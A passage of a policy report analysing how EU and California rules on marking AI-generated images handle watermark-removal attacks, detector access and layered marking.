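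The words "technically feasible" limit what the law requires. The Commission wrote that a provider need not use a technique that nobody has developed or brought to market. It also defined the state of the art as accepted good practice, which may exclude the latest experimental research. If no available watermark withstands an adaptive attack, a provider can probably still comply by using a vulnerable one. But it must upgrade as better methods become accepted practice, and it cannot argue that a method is infeasible just because its staff lack the skill.

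These guidelines interpret the law and do not change it. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026 and postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

### Two layers of marking

The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and officials will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* web page. The European Commission (2026) listed 95 signatories of the section for providers, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Midjourney and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, were not listed, but the legal duty covers any provider on the EU market, whether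 or not it signs.

In most cases, signatories must put at least two machine-readable marks in an image: signed metadata recording that the image is AI-generated, and an invisible watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues reasoned that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. A provider may use just one mark if it can prove to the authorities that the mark works at least as well as two.

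The requirements apply to the marks together, not to each one. This makes sense for accidental loss, because the watermark can make up for metadata that a website discards. But signed metadata adds almost nothing against someone who wants to hide a picture's origin. The signature exposes changes to the record, but deleting the whole record removes the signature too. The watermark therefore has to provide nearly all the resistance to deliberate removal, which is the property the Waterloo team tested.

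### What the Code requires on deliberate removal

The Code's robustness measure begins with a general commitment that marking and detection must keep working under common alterations and adversarial attacks, as far as is technically feasible and in line with the state of the art.

The more specific commitments are stronger for ordinary edits than for attacks. Signatories "will ensure" that their marks are robust to typical processing, including compression, added noise, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing and rescanning. For malicious behaviour, such as removing or copying a mark or regenerating the content, they will ensure that robustness "is assessed". The measure sets no minimum score.

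Signatories choose which attacks to test, but the attacks must be plausible real-world threats. They must report the results using the same measures as in their reliability tests, such as error rates. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can rely on their own benchmarks and on industry practice. Having outside experts try to break the marks is optional.

This freedom matters because the choice of attack can determine whether a watermark survives. In the Waterloo experiments, an untuned autoencoder defeated only one of the five watermarks, while a tuned one defeated all five. A company could run the untuned version, find that its watermark survived and truthfully report that it had assessed a regeneration attack. That result would be no better evidence of security than a good score on rotation and cropping.

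Regulators could fix this without a new law. Bontcheva and colleagues expected benchmarks to emerge, particularly ones endorsed by the EU's AI Office, and these could include adaptive attacks. Lukas and colleagues designed their method for this kind of testing, but testers would still have to adapt it to each new watermark.

The Code also defines success against malicious behaviour awkwardly. Signatories are to measure whether their system can "verify marking integrity", meaning whether it can detect tampering with a mark. This measure suits forgery better than removal, because the detector cannot distinguish a picture that has lost its watermark from one that never had one. In a laboratory test, the error rate would reveal the loss because the tester knows which pictures were marked, but someone checking a picture online does not.

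### California's wording

In the United States, federal efforts "remain in early stages" and states have taken the lead, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. As originally enacted, the act required this disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible".

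California's phrase sounds stricter than the EU rule because it applied to the disclosure itself, while the EU looks at how well a provider's marks work together. But neither rule requires a provider to do what is not technically feasible.

The phrase also did not specify for whom removal should be difficult. The computing for the RivaGAN attack costs under $10, but building the attack takes considerable skill, which makes removal difficult for the first attacker. Anyone who gets the finished tool can then remove the watermark easily.

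The disclosure also had to convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. A 32-bit watermark can distinguish about 4.3 billion images, less than half the number of images and video frames Google had marked by October 2025. Longer watermarks can carry more, but they reduce image quality somewhat. Providers therefore have a reason to put the details in metadata, which is much easier to remove.

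The Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for services with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that on 30 September California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, which removed that threshold and took effect immediately. While the bill was pending, Morgan Lewis wrote that it would revise the requirements for hidden disclosures. The "extraordinarily difficult to remove" standard may therefore have changed and needs checking against the amended text.

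### What does a missing mark show?

A detected watermark is strong evidence that a picture came from the provider's system, as long as watermarks are hard to forge. The Waterloo team did not test forgery. The absence of a detected watermark is much weaker evidence of where a picture came from. The picture may be real, but it may also come from another company's generator or a system that doesn't mark its output, or someone may have removed the watermark.

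Suppose a newsroom has 1,000 disputed pictures, half of them real and half from one generator that marks everything with RivaGAN. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the real pictures and finds every intact watermark, but recognises only 6.3% of pictures treated with the Waterloo autoencoder. The meaning of a negative result then depends on how many of the AI-generated pictures someone has treated:

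| AI-generated pictures treated | Real pictures not flagged | AI-generated pictures not flagged | Chance that an unflagged picture is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 0 | 0% |
| One in five | 495 | 94 | 16% |
| All | 495 | 469 | 49% |

If every AI-generated picture has been treated to remove its watermark, the newsroom learns almost nothing from a negative result, because the chance that the picture is AI-generated stays close to the 50% it was before the check. A positive result is more reliable. If one in five AI-generated pictures has been treated, about 99% of the flagged pictures are AI-generated.

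All the numbers except the detection rates are invented, but they show why an image should not be treated as real just because no watermark was found. As labels spread, people may become more likely to make this mistake by assuming that a picture without a label is authentic.

Laws can also require marks on real photographs. From 2028, a 2025 amendment to the California Act requires camera and phone makers to offer a hidden disclosure, switched on by default, in what their new devices record. Removal is less of a problem here, because a photographer who wants people to believe a picture has good reason to keep the mark. The main threat becomes forgery, and millions of older photographs will have no mark.

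### Should everyone have access to the detector?

A watermark is of little use to the public if only the provider can check it. Under the Code, signatories must offer a free way to detect each type of mark. The detection method must be open to everyone if the general public may see the content. Smaller providers may charge heavy users in some cases, but regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers always have free access.

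Signatories must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can do this through a standard way to query different detectors, a shared detector, or a public "signpost" in the picture showing which detector to use. Google opened its SynthID Detector in October 2026, and Voss reported that it covers media from OpenAI and Nvidia as well as Google's own.

The Waterloo attack needs no access to the provider's detector, so closing public detectors would not stop it. But a public detector lets attackers check whether the attack worked, which the Waterloo team assumed they could not do. Attackers would then hold back the few treated pictures that still trigger the detector, and a platform searching the whole account would find nothing unusual. Jiang, Zhang and Gong showed that attackers can also use a detector's output to guide the watermark's removal.

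The risk depends on how the provider offers the detector. The Code allows an online service, downloadable software or a public specification that others can implement. An online service can limit the number of queries, as Bontcheva and colleagues encouraged. An attacker can run downloadable software as often as they like, and may be able to optimise an attack against the real detector instead of a surrogate. For the methods the Waterloo team tested, the software would also have to contain the secret key.

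The European Commission wants providers to move towards detectors that run on people's own devices, which would protect privacy because nobody would have to upload a picture to check it. The Commission also wants these detectors to be secure, but none of the five watermarking methods tested in the Waterloo paper was designed to stay secure after its key became public. For watermarks like these, an online service with limits on use is safer, although people must trust the provider with their pictures. The Code allows this, since signatories must protect access to a detector if uncontrolled use could compromise the marks.

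### Is marking still worthwhile?

The best argument for watermarking is that most pictures will probably never be attacked. Someone who shares an AI-generated birthday card has no reason to spend hours removing its watermark. This assumption about behaviour is plausible but has not been measured. Google's tests suggest that a good watermark survives ordinary editing and sharing, so platforms could label a large share of AI-generated images automatically.

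People running frauds and disinformation campaigns are among those with the strongest reason to remove a watermark, and they don't need to develop the attack themselves if they can copy someone else's tuned autoencoder. Signatories of the Code promise not to offer or promote tools meant to circumvent the marks, but this promise does not bind anyone else.

Supporters of layered marking can reply that the layers fail in different ways:

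| Layer | Status under the Code for most images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Required | Anyone can strip it, and some software discards it |
| Invisible watermark | Required | Adaptive attacks |
| Fingerprinting or logging | Optional | False matches, storage costs and privacy |
| Forensic detection, which looks for natural traces of AI generation | Optional | Not yet accurate enough |

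Combining metadata with a watermark works well against accidental loss. But an attacker can strip the metadata and then remove the watermark, so adding metadata barely increases the attacker's work. A further layer helps only if it still works after both are gone.

Fingerprinting, which searches stored descriptions of pictures for a match, is the most promising candidate. Gowal and colleagues explored it for SynthID. The Waterloo attack barely changes how a picture looks, so the altered version should still match its stored description. To avoid a match, an attacker would probably have to change the picture more and lose some of its quality. Lukas and colleagues did not test their attack against fingerprinting, and Bontcheva and colleagues made it optional because of its costs and privacy risks. If a provider doesn't use it, there may be no record that anyone can check once a picture has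 lost both required marks.
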